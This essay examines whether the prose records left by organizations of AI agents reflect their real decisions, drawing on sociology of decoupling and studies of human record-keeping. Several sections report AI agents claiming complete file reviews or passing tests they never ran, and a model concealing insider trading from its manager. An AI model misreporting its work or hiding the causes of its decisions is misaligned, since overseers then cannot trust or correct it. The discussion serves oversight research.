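# Will natural-language audit trails in organizations of AI agents decouple from real decisions?

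## What is an audit trail in an organization of AI agents?

An audit trail is a stored record that outsiders use to try to reconstruct what an organization decided and why. Banks and ministries keep theirs as ledgers, minutes and signed approvals. Companies now give connected tasks to groups of AI agents, which also leave trails, mostly in ordinary prose. Overseers hope this prose shows why a group acted as it did, but it might gradually stop matching the group's real decisions while still looking orderly.

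In this field, an agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal. The model itself only produces text, so the software around it runs the commands it writes, returns the results and calls it again until the work ends. An agent organization is several agents with different roles that communicate and work towards a common goal. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys trading systems and describes designs that copy a trading firm, in which language models acting as analysts, researchers, a trader and a risk team debate before an order goes out.

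### A release decision and the records it leaves

Imagine a company that sells payments software and leaves its releases to three AI agents. On Friday morning, a human engineer asks the manager agent to release the new version that day if it is ready. The manager assigns a worker agent to fix one remaining bug and run the tests. The worker edits some files and reports that the bug is fixed and all tests pass. A reviewer agent says it has read every changed file and approves. The manager publishes the version and tells the engineer that it did so because the tests passed and the reviewer approved. The engineer reads that message and doesn't check further.

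| Record | Who writes it | For whom | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-agent messages | The agents | Other agents, and later any overseer | The assignment, the worker's report, the review with its approval |
| Written reasoning, also called chain of thought | Each agent's model, before it answers or acts | The model itself, which builds on it; sometimes a monitor | The manager weighing the deadline against the risk |
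| Action log | The surrounding software | Engineers and auditors | Commands run, files opened, results returned |
| Final report | The manager | The human in charge | "Released: tests passed, reviewer approved" |

The agents write the messages, the reasoning and the final report. The action log is the only record in the table that they don't write; the software fills it in as the commands run.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, used this difference to measure how much of the work reaches the reader of a final report. They matched the claims in each report to the actions in the log for 5,851 recorded sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. The median session held 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. When the researchers gave a model only the report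 and asked it to list the kinds of action behind it, the list scored about 0.2 against the log, where 1 is a perfect match. A summary has to leave things out, so these figures don't show that the agents did anything wrong, but they do show that an overseer who reads only the last message learns little about what the agent did.

Real systems keep more kinds of record than the example. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) lists the coordinating program's decisions, calls to models and tools, policy decisions and human review outcomes, and proposes arranging these records into "causal decision paths" from a prompt to an action. Audit trails are less complete in practice. In the studies that Ren and colleagues surveyed, reasoning text was among the most common records, while human approvals and links from an order to the intent behind it were among the rarest. None of the studies kept every record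 an auditor would need to reconstruct a single decision.

*When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) sets the standard that someone who was absent should be able to reconstruct what happened from evidence they can check themselves. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability (an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and who was responsible), auditability (the system keeps enough trustworthy evidence to determine this) and auditing (the work of reconstruction). In one of its cases, an agent reads customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both actions but omits the earlier attempt that a policy check blocked, the rewording, and the human approval on the second try, so the auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the rules or got around them. The paper also proves that if the log format lacks a field that a rule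 depends on, no number of logged events can establish whether the agents kept the rule. Suppose the payments company requires reviewers to open every changed file, but its software does not record which files an agent opens. Then the only evidence that the reviewer opened them all is its own statement that it read them.

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) points out that even with a full log of events, reviewers must still work out which actions and checks mattered for a particular conclusion. This is hard. On one benchmark that Ren and colleagues cite, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5 percent of failed multi-agent runs, and the decisive step in only 14.2 percent.

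### The hope that readable agents are safer agents

The argument that people can trust such systems because they can read them dates from 2023, when agents built on language models were new. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made it in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. A language agent keeps files of plain sentences that serve as its beliefs, goals, plans and observations, and the surrounding program feeds these sentences to the model whenever it has to choose an action. Their main example was Smallville, a simulated town whose residents each ran on a language model and a written memory. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking neighbours for their votes. Anyone could find out what Sam was planning by reading his file.

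From this they argued that language agents would reduce the chance that humanity permanently loses control to artificial general intelligence, if someone builds it. They started with an earlier estimate of roughly 10 percent and lowered it to about 0.05 percent in one illustrative calculation and 1.9 percent in a more cautious one. The lower figure includes a tenfold reduction for readability, because overseers can detect a dangerous plan written in plain language and shut the agent down.

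They also considered whether the underlying model might have goals of its own. They replied that the model isn't told its outputs drive an agent, so it has no reason to mislead. They added that its weights (the numbers set by training) stay fixed while the agent runs, so it would have to store any long-term scheme in the memory file, where people could read it. This reply is weaker now that developers train models on whole agent tasks, often with one reward for an entire run, because a model can learn during training how its text steers an agent. A bias can also operate without the memory file. If training has strongly inclined the manager agent to ship on time, that bias will affect every release without ever being written down. A commenter on the forum version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper asked a related question about how much of a person's real beliefs and desires text can capture.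 The commenter was worried about competence, but the question matters just as much for oversight.

A related argument from the same year was that if people build an agent out of model calls that each solve a task they understand, and connect the calls through messages they can read, then a person would approve of every step in light of the goal, and overseers can stop any step they dislike. Such an agent can also reach the same overall ability with a less powerful model, because some of the ability comes from the structure. Critics immediately replied that builders would go on to train the whole system end to end on results, which seemed to them a faster route to capable agents. They expected this training to make the steps less readable and the written reasoning less accurate about its causes. Defenders expected the steps to stay comprehensible, at least on the surface, but agreed that for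 questions of any fixed difficulty, the written reasoning would become less faithful as models learned to answer without it.

As of 2026, audit trails are still fairly readable. The coding agents that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, for example, describe their work in clear English. The disagreement is therefore about whether such descriptions give the true causes of the agents' decisions.

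### Three ways a readable record can fail

Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason names what caused the decision. A record can be readable but unfaithful, and it can also misstate facts.

An audit trail can omit a cause of a decision even when every sentence in it is true. The manager's note to the engineer accurately mentions the tests and the approval, but leaves out the engineer's request for a Friday release. Without that deadline, the manager would have waited for a second review. Ren and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which researchers put GPT-4 under pressure as a trader and gave it inside information. In most runs it traded on the information, and it usually concealed this when it explained the trade to its manager.

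An *idle reason* is a real consideration that the trail cites but that had no influence on the decision. For example, the manager cites the reviewer's approval but would have released over an objection too. Ren and colleagues also report tests on financial classification tasks in which models' explanations of which inputs mattered did not match what drove their answers. Such a mismatch can combine both faults, omitting an input that drove the answer and crediting one that did not.

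An audit trail can contain a false statement, as when a worker writes that all tests pass but has run none. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found this statement in a real session whose log contained only text searches through the test files. They suggest that the agent may well have believed it, but whether it did makes little difference to an auditor.

The reviewer's claim to have read everything can be checked the same way. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested claims of that kind on twelve models. One of its five tasks asked for a go or no-go decision on shipping a payments service. All the files fit within each model's context window, and a file counted as opened if a single line unique to it reached the model. Even so, the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 52.8 percent of those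 incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, in another 27.5 percent it didn't mention the gap, and in the rest it admitted the gap.

Agents that falsely claimed a full review also missed 58.2 percent of the faults that the researchers had planted, against 32.4 percent for agents that had opened every file. In a separate experiment, telling six of the models to delegate to subagents led to more complete reviews, but 83 to 100 percent of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading, depending on the model. Smyth and colleagues chose demanding tasks because simpler ones did not reliably bring out the behaviour, so these rates can't be generalized to all agent work.

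Detecting the three failures requires different evidence. A good action log exposes a false statement about an action because it records, for example, whether a test command ran. The log is much less useful for detecting an omitted cause or an idle reason, because it shows what happened, and detecting either one requires knowing what would have happened without that cause or reason.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had considered an early form of this problem. In a 2023 experiment by Miles Turpin and colleagues, models given a hint towards one answer wrote reasoning that supported that answer and never mentioned the hint. The result did not persuade Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who could not reproduce it with GPT-4 and thought that nobody would give a working agent a biased prompt. Their second reason fails inside an organization, where agents regularly prompt one another. For example, "We need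 this out on Friday" is a biased prompt, and the manager may pass it on to the reviewer without considering its effect.

### Why readable steps need not explain the whole

Even if every message is true and sensible, an overseer may not know why the team gets good results, because the reason lies in how the builders arrived at the messages.

Developers can design each step to do something they have reason to trust (run the tests, have a second agent look for faults, hold the release if it finds any) and expect good releases because the procedure is good. Or they can let training adjust the agents' messages towards whatever produces good releases. Optimization pressure is the push that training or selection exerts on everything that affects the reward, including text. Under enough of it, the reviewer's stock phrase "minor concerns noted" might become the manager's signal to hold the release,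 while "approved with confidence" means very little. An auditor would understand the words but not how they affected the manager's decision. Most real systems lie between these two approaches, and the closer they are to the second, the less a readable transcript explains their decisions.

A system of agents can also have properties that no single step shows. In credit simulations that Ren and colleagues describe, each agent passed a fairness check when tested alone, yet together the agents disadvantaged one group.

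### What decoupling means here

Decoupling is a lasting gap between the formal records or policies an organization maintains and what its people or agents do. The term comes from the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who applied it to human organizations. For agents, we can usefully split the connection between record and decision into two links. The sender link runs from the real causes of an agent's choice to the message it writes. In the release example, this link fails if the reviewer approves because of the deadline but writes about code quality. The receiver link runs from a message to what the agent that reads it then decides. It fails if the manager would ship regardless of what the reviewer wrote.

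Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) audit a simulated company in *RelLedger*. Its agents consult their history with a colleague before deciding whether to report an event, and the shared record then determines which facts later decisions can use. The researchers reassign roles and rewrite histories to find out what drove the choice to report. They then trace the delivered information into later decisions to see whether it changed them.

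At the payments company, it would be evidence of decoupling if moving the deadline changed the release decision but not the stated reasons, if releases went out even when approvals were replaced with objections, or if reports kept listing test runs missing from the log, month after month, and nobody corrected them. In each case the paperwork would stay complete and tidy, which distinguishes decoupling from bad record-keeping. Evidence against decoupling would be messages that change when the causes of a decision change, objections that stop releases, and errors that someone notices and repairs. A bad decision with an accurate record is not a sign of decoupling, nor is a single false report or a short summary.

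By this standard, a finding by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich is suggestive. When an agent followed its plan, its report tended to match the log. The further an agent strayed, the more its report resembled the abandoned plan, with a correlation of about 0.55 across 2,327 sessions, so the least orderly work had the most orderly record. The measure is coarse because it relies on the order of a few claims per report, and it covers what agents did but not why they did it.

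Finding out what caused a decision requires changing something and running the decision again, which is difficult with agents because they can decide differently even when nothing has changed. In tests on three finance tasks that Ren and colleagues cite, the most advanced models gave the same result on identical inputs only 50 to 96 percent of the time. If the manager ships a release on Friday but holds it in a rerun with a later deadline, the deadline may have mattered, or the manager may have decided differently anyway. Distinguishing between the two takes many reruns with each deadline.

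## Why do the records of human organizations come apart from practice?

The best-known explanation comes from Meyer and Rowan (1977). *Institutionalized Organizations* argues that formal structure wins approval from outsiders, and that an organization can need this approval more than it needs efficient coordination of complicated work, the usual explanation for formal structure. The argument was meant to explain why modern organizations have so many formal offices, policies and procedures even though researchers kept finding that members broke the rules, left decisions unimplemented and made inspections too vague to matter. Meyer and Rowan wrote about formal structure in general, but their argument also applies to records, because outsiders mostly learn about a policy or an inspection from the paperwork.

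### Keeping the form and doing the work another way

Outsiders reward organizations for having what laws, professions and public opinion say a proper organization should have, such as a safety department, a personnel office or a set of accredited courses. Meyer and Rowan call the beliefs behind these forms myths, because people assume that the forms serve their purpose, whether or not anyone has checked. An organization that adopts the forms gains legitimacy, meaning that others accept it as proper and stop questioning it. Legitimacy brings money, customers and protection from blame, while an organization without the forms looks negligent. One of their examples is a firm that pays for economic forecasts that perhaps nobody reads or believes. The forecasts reassure investors, and if the plan fails, managers can point to them as proof of prudence.

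The forms then interfere with the work. They are general, while the work varies from case to case, so a compulsory curriculum may not suit the pupils in a particular classroom. They also conflict with one another, because they come from outsiders with different demands. Meyer and Rowan remark that everyone from the various governments down to individual teachers may claim to decide what a school teaches.

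An organization in this position has only unattractive options. It can ignore the forms and lose support, or follow them rigidly and let everyone see that they don't work. It can discredit the forms by admitting that they don't fit the work, or promise reform and so concede that the way it operates now is flawed. Decoupling avoids all of these problems because the organization keeps the forms but does the work another way. Managers delegate to professionals and don't inspect their work closely. Goals become vague, as when a hospital aims to treat patients rather than cure them, and data on results disappear. Staff settle practical problems among themselves, sometimes against the rules.

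This arrangement lasts only if nobody inspects it closely, since a serious inspection would put the inconsistency on record. Meyer and Rowan therefore expected such organizations to avoid inspection or turn it into a ceremony, and to rely on displays of good faith in which everyone assumes that everyone else is doing their job. Accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government departments often help by accepting credentials and vague goals at face value, because checking would be disruptive for them too. *Do policymakers mean what they say?* disputes even the common assumption that policymakers who promote a practice expect organizations to take it seriously.

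### Where the theory expects no gap

Meyer and Rowan thought that only some organizations decouple, and they placed organizations on a continuum according to what their survival depends on. Producers at one end have a routine, well-understood technology and an output that buyers can judge. Their survival depends on efficiency, so they inspect the work and keep structure and activity closely aligned. Schools, research units and government offices at the other end have uncertain methods and results that are hard to appraise. A high school graduate, for example, is much harder to discredit than a car, which customers can inspect and a court can condemn.

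An organization can move along this continuum. In Meyer and Rowan's account, American schools moved from providing specific training, judged by strict standards of efficiency, to providing a vaguer service, judged by certificates. The theory predicts the widest gaps between records and practice where results are hard to judge and outsiders reward form and make conflicting demands. It also predicts that tidy records and a lack of real inspection will tend to occur together, so a tidy record may not be a sign of a healthy organization.

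The 1977 paper illustrated its theory but did not test it. Ten years later, Zucker (1987), in *Institutional Theories of Organization*, found that researchers had examined the theory in pieces and had seldom tested its causal predictions. She also noted that any observed gap between rule and practice could be explained more simply by members' lack of commitment to the rule. Some of the evidence she reviewed went against decoupling. In a sample of 111 American art museums, those under strong outside pressure were more alike in how they divided staff and money between artistic and administrative work, so the pressure had changed their core work as well as their paperwork.

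Tolbert and Zucker (1994), in *Institutional Analyses of Organizations*, raised a conceptual objection to Meyer and Rowan's account. People who take a procedure for granted as necessary will follow it, so it should shape their behaviour. Members who maintain a procedure for show doubt its value. On this view, Meyer and Rowan used one word both for beliefs that govern conduct and for procedures kept for show. The objection narrows the conditions under which records and practice would differ, but doesn't rule out such gaps. Members who share outsiders' belief in a procedure have little reason to work around it unless it is impractical. Decoupling is most likely for requirements that outsiders value and members regard as a formality.

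### When people follow the policy and it still fails

The gap described so far is between a policy and what people do. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this policy-practice decoupling. They distinguish it from means-ends decoupling, in which people carry out the policy faithfully but it does little to achieve its goal. They argue that means-ends decoupling has become the more common and more consequential problem, because demands for accountability and transparency now push organizations to do what their policies require.

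The payments company from the release example could have either kind of decoupling. Suppose its rule is that a reviewer must read every changed file. In the policy-practice case, the reviewer agent opens only three of ten files but still approves the release in the proper form. In the means-ends case, it reads all ten and its approval is true, but the faults that cost customers money arise when the new version exchanges data with the banks' systems, and nobody can find them by reading the files. A log of opened files would reveal the partial review but not the uselessness of the full one, which the company could detect only by comparing reviews with what later went wrong.

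Bromley and Powell name three consequences when organizations monitor activities that have no clear link to the goal: internal structures grow more complex, reform never ends, and resources move away from the core goals. At the payments company, this might mean adding a second reviewer after a bad release, then a checklist, then a new checklist, while nobody has time to monitor the payments themselves. Both kinds of decoupling can occur in one organization. Hasle studied how four large Greenlandic companies handled their work environment, which top managers called a high priority, and found policy-practice decoupling at the top and means-ends decoupling at the local level.

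Only policy-practice decoupling fits the definition used for agents in the previous section. But means-ends decoupling also matters for audit trails, because a rule that agents must explain their decisions is a means of helping an overseer learn what caused them. Every agent could obey the rule and write a reason for every decision, and the overseer could still be unable to learn the causes from those reasons.

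### Records written for a different reader

Meyer and Rowan explain why organizations keep up appearances, but they say less about the person filling in the form. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel had studied that person ten years earlier, after an attempt to use a clinic's files for research went badly. In *"Good" Organizational Reasons for "Bad" Clinic Records*, Garfinkel (1967) reports that his team examined 661 cases to learn how a psychiatric outpatient clinic at the University of California, Los Angeles chose which applicants to treat. The files almost always included the patient's sex and usually the age, but included an occupation in only 39 percent of cases. They were least complete on how the clinic reached its decisions. Half did not identify the staff member responsible for the intake conference, the meeting that considered whether to accept the patient. In fewer than 10 percent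 of cases, coders could read directly from the file whether staff had planned or improvised that meeting.

Garfinkel found reasons other than carelessness, some of them economic. Staff could record someone's sex at a glance, but a work history took an interview, and they had to collect much of this information for future purposes that nobody could specify. Clinicians also valued paperwork less than treatment. They could not predict when a supervisor might use a file to review their work, and they knew that candour could harm their careers. Some reported informally, in ways that protected their other duties and kept management conveniently misinformed.

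Even conscientious staff distorted the record. A clinician who knew that neither "yes" nor "no" fitted a patient still had to tick one, and adding a note in the margin would have meant doing the same for many other answers. The terms on the form also changed meaning whenever the clinic changed its procedures, even though the wording stayed the same.

Better management could have reduced some of these problems, but Garfinkel thought the main one would remain. An outsider wants to read a file like a record of instalment payments, where anyone who knows the rules can work out what happened and notice a missing entry. The clinic's staff instead collected fragments that could later help show, perhaps to a court or a medical authority, that the clinic had treated the patient properly. Scrappy files suited this purpose because a competent insider who knew the people and the routines could assemble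 the fragments in whatever way the occasion required.

Archivists traditionally trusted records because they believed people made them to get work done, not for posterity. *What is Recorded is Never Simply 'What Happened'* (Trace, 2002) describes how scholars in the field came to doubt this during the preceding decade. Garfinkel's clinic illustrates one reason for doubt, since its staff wrote with a later reader in mind from the start.

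Sometimes that reader is an auditor. *The Audit Society* (1997), by the British accounting scholar Michael Power, examines the rapid spread of auditing from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management. Auditors can't observe most of the work in these areas, and often lack the expertise to judge it. They therefore tend to check the organization's own controls, including whether it has procedures, whether someone signs them off, and whether the files are complete. In quality certification, for example, the inspector confirms that a manufacturer has a documented system for managing quality, but a manufacturer with such a system can still make consistently mediocre products.

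Organizations respond by making themselves easy to audit. Power described two ways this goes wrong. An organization may set up a separate compartment to deal with the auditors while the work carries on as before, which is decoupling in Meyer and Rowan's sense. Or the audit may change the work itself, which Power called colonization, as when professionals begin to favour whatever leaves good evidence. The paperwork then matches the practice quite well, but only because people have changed the practice to suit it. Power based his argument on his interpretation of many fields and did not measure how often either happens, so it supports the mechanism better than any claim about frequency.

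### Gradual change that nobody decides on

Records can diverge from practice even when nobody is seeking outside approval or writing for a future reader. In two well-studied disasters, competent people moved away from the original standard in small steps that each seemed reasonable at the time.

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber rings were supposed to seal the joint, and the design assumed that the gas would not damage them. Engineers first found damage in 1981. According to the sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), they investigated, calculated that the ring would still seal with considerably more damage than they had seen, and classified the risk as acceptable. The next flights came back safely, which seemed to confirm the analysis.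 When worse damage appeared, they repeated the procedure and accepted that too. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to treat as normal what it would earlier have treated as a warning.

Vaughan concluded that the managers had mostly followed the safety rules, including the rules for waiving a requirement, although she had expected to find them breaking rules under pressure to launch. The presidential commission that investigated the accident had been harsher on the managers, and Vaughan's account does not remove their responsibility for the final decision. But it explains how a review process could approve a dangerous design even though its engineering documents recorded what people believed. The meaning of "acceptable" had changed, much as the terms on Garfinkel's forms changed meaning while the wording stayed the same.

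The last approval was misleading in a more ordinary way. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against launching in the forecast cold. NASA managers challenged them, and Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation. Thiokol then faxed NASA a signed page that presented an engineering assessment in favour of launch and left out the engineers' objection. The senior officials who gave the final permission did not know the engineers had objected.

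In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, an army officer and organizational scholar, traces a disaster to a different cause. In April 1994, two American fighter jets patrolling the no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two American army helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. The written procedures should have prevented this by putting all aircraft under common control, with shared schedules, radio frequencies and identification codes. But over about three years of operations, the units had adapted these rules to their own daily work. Inside the zone, for example, the helicopters stayed on the radio frequency meant for flights outside it and used the wrong identification code.

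Snook called this practical drift, the slow uncoupling of local practice from written procedure. People write the rules for the rare occasions when all the units depend on one another. On ordinary days the units hardly affect one another, so the rules seem excessive and a local shortcut does no harm. Each unit still assumes that the others are following the written rules. When the rare occasion arrives, the units act on assumptions about one another that have long been false. Vaughan's engineers revised their standard through official reviews, whereas Snook's units stopped following theirs without changing it, so only Snook's case left a written rule that an investigator could compare with practice.

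Snook also asked why nobody on the radar plane controlling the area stepped in. One controller was responsible for aircraft travelling to the zone and another for aircraft inside it. The helicopters had crossed into the zone without changing frequency, so each controller could think the other was responsible for them. Other officers on board were supervising both controllers. Snook compared the crew with bystanders at an emergency, who are less likely to act when other people present could do so. Extra supervisors make a process look safer on paper, but in practice they can give each person a reason to believe that someone else has checked.

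### How much of this is deception?

Some decoupling is plainly deliberate. In *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, Westphal and Zajac (2001) studied large American companies that announced share buybacks at a time when outsiders wanted proof that managers were under control. Some of these companies did not carry out the buybacks. Much of the later research followed this lead and treated decoupling as calculated deceit. Meyer and Rowan had earlier taken a different view, writing that the confidence and good faith that ceremony produces are "in no way fraudulent", because people who publicly commit themselves to a structure often work hard behind the scenes to make it work.

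*Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) compared 17 multinational companies with social responsibility policies to find out when each account holds. The companies were grouped by industry and size, with each group including at least one that carried out its policy and one that largely did not. The study draws on interviews with 169 executives and 190 outsiders, including campaigners, regulators and unions. Gaps between policy and practice were intentional where outsiders could not see what happened inside the companies, and depended on how managers perceived their interests. When outsiders wanted incompatible things, the gaps emerged without a plan. Head office left the response to local managers because, as an executive at a chemicals company put it, "we can't manage everything from the center." Those managers interpreted the demands differently and acted accordingly.

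Seventeen companies are too few to estimate how common each pattern is. Executives also have a reason to describe a deliberate gap as confusion, so the interviews may understate deceit. Even so, the study agrees with the older cases that a record can mislead its readers without anyone intending it to. Garfinkel's clinicians were sometimes not fully truthful, but most of the defects in their files had other causes. Vaughan's engineers believed their own documents, and nobody in Snook's account intended to mislead anyone. Auditors will therefore miss such gaps if they look only for lies.

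### Is the gap harmful?

There is a good case that decoupling is often useful. It lets an organization satisfy outsiders whose demands conflict, and lets staff respond to the case in front of them instead of the average case that the rule describes. Meyer and Rowan thought that it also reduces disputes and that loosely coupled organizations might be more effective in the long run, but they took no position on whether the overall effect is good. Garfinkel completely agreed with a similar defence of the clinic, that its files existed to serve treatment and not research, so they were bad only for someone with an outsider's questions.

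As that concession shows, decoupling is fairly harmless only as long as nobody relies on the record as a description of the work. When the fighter pilots and helicopter crews did rely on it, local habits that had saved everyone trouble for three years became lethal. Crilly and colleagues also point out that when outsiders can't see into companies, they can't tell which ones are trustworthy, and this discourages them from cooperating with any. A gap between record and practice can defeat the purpose of an audit trail even if it helps the people doing the work and the work is excellent.

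How much a gap matters, how large such gaps are and what reduces them are partly questions of measurement, but any remedy has to fit the cause. The cases contain five causes, which can operate together but would respond to different changes:

- Outsiders reward the form. They give approval, money or protection for having the procedure, and can't easily judge the result. This gap should shrink when they start to judge results.
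- Accurate recording costs too much. It takes time from work that people consider more important. Cheaper recording should help here, and so should asking for less.
- The writer has a different reader in mind. The record is there to justify the work to a court, a supervisor or an auditor, and someone else later tries to use it as a description. Making recording free would not solve this, and might only produce longer justifications.
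- Practice adapts locally, a little at a time. No one decides to abandon the standard, so the gap should grow with the time since anyone last compared the rule with the work.
- Responsibility is diffuse. Several people could check or object, and each assumes that another has done so. Adding one more reviewer can make this worse, while making one named person answerable for the check should make it better.

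## How large is the gap in human organizations, and what narrows it?

To measure the gap between a record and the work, researchers need a second account of the same work from someone who did not write the record. Getting one is expensive, and people who keep records seldom welcome it. Most early research on decoupling therefore consisted of case studies, which show that a gap exists but not how wide it is. The few measurements come mainly from hospitals, large companies and factories.

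### Doctors' notes and observed examinations

Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, compared what nine emergency physicians wrote with what they did. All nine were licensed doctors still in specialist training, and they worked at the same two teaching hospitals. Observers followed each physician through 20 patient visits, recorded the conversations and noted every step of the physical examination on a standard form. The researchers told the physicians that the study was about how they used their time, so that nobody would take unusual care over the notes.

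One part of such a note, the review of systems, lists the parts of the body about which the doctor asked for symptoms, up to 14. The typical note listed all 14, while the typical recording contained questions or answers on five of them. The researchers could confirm 38.5 percent of the listed areas from the recordings. Much of the excess came from a stock sentence saying that all other systems were negative, which appeared in 97 of 177 notes. The researchers counted it as a claim to have covered every area. When they ignored that sentence, the confirmed share rose to 54.2 percent.

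For the physical examination, the researchers counted only entries that an observer could have verified. They counted "lungs clear to auscultation", which implies that the doctor used a stethoscope, but not "respirations unlabored". Observers confirmed 53.2 percent of the counted entries.

The errors were concentrated in examinations unrelated to the patient's main complaint. Among patients with abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, observers could not confirm 3 of 55 examinations of that region, compared with 27 of 33 ear, nose and throat examinations. Among chest patients, they could not confirm 4 of 38 heart and lung examinations, compared with 22 of 26 ear, nose and throat examinations. These notes would seldom have misled a colleague reading about the patient's main problem, but they would often have misled an auditor who treated every line as equally reliable.

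The extra lines were probably for the payer. American public health insurance has tied payment to documentation since 1995, and hospital software can fill in standard phrases automatically. The study did not test either cause. It found that each physician's accuracy was similar at both hospitals, and that notes prepared with a scribe's help were about as accurate as the others, although it was too small to detect modest differences.

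Nine physicians from one training programme can't represent the profession. Three others withdrew their data after learning the study's real purpose, and their notes may have been worse. Most observers were undergraduates, who may have missed things a doctor would notice, such as an examination that takes only a glance. An unconfirmed entry is therefore not always false, but such oversights seem unlikely to explain a difference as large as that between 3 in 55 and 27 in 33.

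### Checklists that teams start and don't finish

Surgical teams use a World Health Organization (WHO) safety checklist to confirm points such as the patient's identity and the planned procedure. They go through it in stages before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* reviewed 26 studies, 13 of which measured compliance. Teams started the checklist in more than 90 percent of operations, but observed completion rates varied widely between studies. Completion was lowest for the last stage, at below 50 percent. A hospital that counts how often its teams start the checklist could report excellent figures even if many of the checks never happen.

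Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, also found poor adherence to individual items at a specialist children's hospital. They attributed it to how the hospital had introduced and explained the checklist. This suggests that some gaps exist because staff never learned what the form required of them, rather than because they were evading it.

Even a completed checklist item may mean little, because people can meet a requirement in form to satisfy those who check, without letting it govern the work. This is known as ceremonial compliance. Periop Leader, a trade publication, summarizes a study of 591 operations that tried to measure it by distinguishing adherence to the checklist from purposeful completion of its items. Adherence was about 96 percent whether or not the operation was later delayed, usually by missing or faulty equipment. Purposeful completion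 was 80.5 percent in operations without delays and 77.1 percent in operations with them. The difference is small and doesn't prove that more careful checking would have prevented the delays, but a manager who saw only the adherence figures could not have told the two groups apart.

### Buybacks that companies announce and don't carry out

Company records allow much larger samples, because researchers can compare an announcement with later transactions without observing people at work. In a share buyback, a company returns cash to its owners by buying its own shares. The board approves a written plan that gives the number of shares but usually no dates. Westphal and Zajac compared these plans with the shares companies later bought, using data on 412 large and medium-sized American companies between 1985 and 1991.

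In an average year with an open plan, a company bought 9 percent of the shares available under it. The researchers followed each plan for five years, and at that rate a company would buy less than half of what it had announced. The companies had also left an average of 57 percent of the shares in their earlier plans unbought. Westphal and Zajac had previously found a plainer gap in executive pay. Many companies had adopted long-term incentive plans that were supposed to tie managers' pay to shareholders' interests, but 54 percent of those plans never granted anyone a share.

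They also found that companies bought fewer shares when the chief executive had more power over the board, and when their directors also sat on the boards of companies that had not carried out their own plans. Both patterns fit the idea that managers protect their control of the company's cash and learn from others that an announcement may be enough. Neither effect is large. When the chief executive's power was one standard deviation above average, annual purchases were about 0.4 percentage points lower, compared with an average of 9 percent.

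We also can't tell from unbought shares what managers intended. Westphal and Zajac acknowledge that a company may need the money for a new project or a price war, although they argue that such accidents would not produce the patterns they found. The finance professor David Ikenberry took a milder view in *Some stock repurchase plans just empty promises* (2009), a university news release about a later study, concluding that companies sometimes announce buybacks they never plan to pursue, but that this is rare and most programmes have sound economic motives. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a company that buys 40 percent of the shares it announced falls far short of its announcement but still carries out a real buyback.

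### What army officers say about their own reports

The evidence about the US Army comes from discussions with officers, because nobody compared the Army's reports with the work. For *Lying to Ourselves*, Wong and Gerras (2015), both retired army officers who work at the Army War College, spoke with scores of officers, from captains to former brigade commanders. They concluded that officers routinely certify training and other tasks that they have not done to standard, and that many have become "ethically numb" to doing so.

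Officers' accounts of their own conduct can't show what share of reports is false, because officers may repeat a familiar grievance or describe the worst cases because those are memorable. But Wong and Gerras also cite figures suggesting that some false reporting was almost unavoidable. A 2002 study at the college found that higher headquarters required company commanders to complete 297 days of training in a year with 256 days available. In 2012, inspectors visited 16 locations where units were preparing for deployment and found none where companies could complete all the mandatory tasks. It was seldom acceptable to report a task as undone. If the 2002 figures are right, a commander who reported everything complete was certifying at least 41 days of training that could not have fitted into the year.

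Unlike the doctors, who could have examined more or written less, the officers faced a requirement that nobody could meet, and the reporting system gave them no way to say so. Shortening the list or letting officers report what they left undone would help more here than having more honest officers.

### Why nobody knows the general rate

Published gaps are probably wider than typical ones, so these results don't show how unreliable organizational records are in general. Researchers mostly looked where they already suspected a gap, since few people would pay observers to shadow staff whose records nobody doubts. Wall Street had long speculated about empty buyback announcements before anyone counted them. The agency behind the American documentation rules had called the rules potentially outdated before Berdahl and colleagues published their study.

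Studies can also understate the gap. Organizations and people with the most to hide can refuse to take part or withdraw, as the three physicians did. People can also be more careful than usual while researchers are watching, which would narrow the gap during the study.

The percentages also measure different things. One is based on lines in a medical note and another on shares bought on the stock market, so averaging them would be meaningless. Comparisons within a study are more informative. For example, the same doctors kept accurate notes on one part of the body and inaccurate notes on another, which gives some evidence about when a record can be trusted. An even better comparison would test whether changing the conditions under which people write records changes the gap.

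### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues did this in a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reported the readings to the state's pollution control board. The factory chose and paid the auditor.

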